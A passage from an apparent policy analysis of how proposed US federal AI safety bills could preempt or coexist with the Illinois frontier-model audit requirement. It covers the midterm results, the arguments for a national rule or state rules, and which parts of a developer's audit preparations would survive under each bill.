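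| MONITOR Act | Evaluation and approval before release | Independent verification organization | Floor | — | Introduced December 3 |

### What the midterm results change

Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections and take over in January 2027. Bills that have not passed expire with the old Congress on January 3, so sponsors will have to reintroduce H.R. 9925 and the others. Republicans will also lose the committee chairmanships that Ted Cruz and Brett Guthrie held while they pushed for preemption.

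The new majority makes it very unlikely that Congress will ban state AI laws without replacing them. Preemption in exchange for strong federal duties is still possible, because Trahan and two other Democrats sponsored such a bill in July. President Trump can veto a bill that preserves state laws, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. A stalemate is therefore quite likely, and it would leave the Illinois audit in place for January 2028.

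### One national rule or several state ones

The best argument for a single national rule is that catastrophic risks cross state borders. A company normally trains one model and releases it everywhere, so a second state's audit would often examine the same records at extra cost. A federal agency can also license evaluators, use classified information about threats and stop a dangerous release nationwide. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, supported the FRONTIER Act in a statement published by Capitol Releases because he wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers". Such a market would be easier to build if auditing firms could apply for one license and sell the same service to every developer.

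Only Illinois requires an audit, so the burden of conflicting state audits is still hypothetical. The argument about conflicting audits would become much stronger if Massachusetts enacted its proposal for evaluations every four months and other states added different methods or schedules.

State authority matters most when a federal law is weak or out of date. States passed frontier safety laws while Congress passed none, and a permanent federal ceiling would prevent them from responding if the federal system failed. Under the July bill, for example, the Under Secretary could raise the computing and spending thresholds but could not lower them, so a dangerous model might fall below them if training became cheaper. A state could argue that the preemption clause does not cover such a model, since the bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers only frontier models, but it might have to win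 that argument in court before it could act. Nat Purser of the AI auditing organization AVERI told Hashim that a law preempting state safety laws should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time".

For now, a federal floor would keep most of the benefit of uniformity. Under the Illinois clause on federal substitutes, one federal audit could satisfy both governments without preemption, and other states could copy that clause. If states refused to accept a good federal audit, Congress would have a better case for a ceiling and could pass one then.

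### Which preparations for Illinois would survive

In March, a developer had reason to doubt whether any audit duty would bind it. From June on, the leading House proposals included an audit duty, so most of the doubt was about which audit would apply. If a bill like the July FRONTIER Act were the only realistic threat to the Illinois law, a developer covered by both would almost certainly face some audit, a higher chance than the 0.8 in the earlier example. A court could still strike down the Illinois duty without replacing it, but there is no known challenge so far.

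A developer could therefore build the shared parts of its audit program now and delay the parts specific to Illinois.

| Part of an Illinois-ready program | Preemption with no federal audit | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act (July) | Revised FRONTIER, SAFE and MONITOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test records | No longer required for an audit, but reusable | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Published framework | Keep only if useful elsewhere | Keep, with changes to meet federal rules | Keep, with changes to meet federal minimum requirements | Keep, perhaps with additions |
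| Senior staff with authority over safety | Reusable | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Secure access to documents | Mostly wasted | Keep | Keep | Keep; SAFE would add access to models |
| Auditor contract | Wasted | Replace unless the auditor gets a federal license | Change the dates and scope; very large developers add a verifier | Keep |
| Illinois disclosure statement and fee | Wasted | Wasted while preemption lasts | Replace with a similar federal registration | Keep |

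Of the two other preemptive drafts, the September Senate draft would have imposed a duty of care, which would have made test records valuable as evidence in court but would not by itself have required an auditor. Anthropic's draft would have required evaluators but no federal license, so a developer might have been able to keep the firm it had hired for Illinois.

The last column of the table assumes that the bills' protection for "stronger" state laws covers the Illinois audit. A developer could argue that an audit of whether a company kept its own promises is weaker than a federal evaluation of its models. If that argument succeeded, the developer might no longer need a separate auditor, but the records and access rules would still be useful.

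A federal replacement could also give developers more time. If Congress enacted the July bill on July 1, 2027, the Illinois audit would probably never begin, and developers would have until July 1, 2028 to hire a federal compliance auditor. A company that needed six months to prepare could start on January 1, 2028, six months later than under the strict reading of the Illinois act. The Under Secretary might not publish the minimum requirements for frameworks until December 28, 2027, so a company that finished its framework early might have to revise it. If Congress instead enacted the SAFE AI Act that day, most federal duties would not begin until January 2029, and the Illinois audit would probably operate without a federal equivalent throughout 2028.

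Developers may hire auditors sooner for a reason unrelated to these bills. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, Hashim and colleagues report. Congress has passed no law requiring such audits, but developers have good reason to comply because the administration can influence their releases. A developer that meets the deadline will have an auditor a year before Illinois requires one, and could later extend the contract to cover the Illinois audit if the auditor is independent enough. The hiring date alone would therefore be almost useless as evidence of whether the company was preparing for the Illinois requirement.
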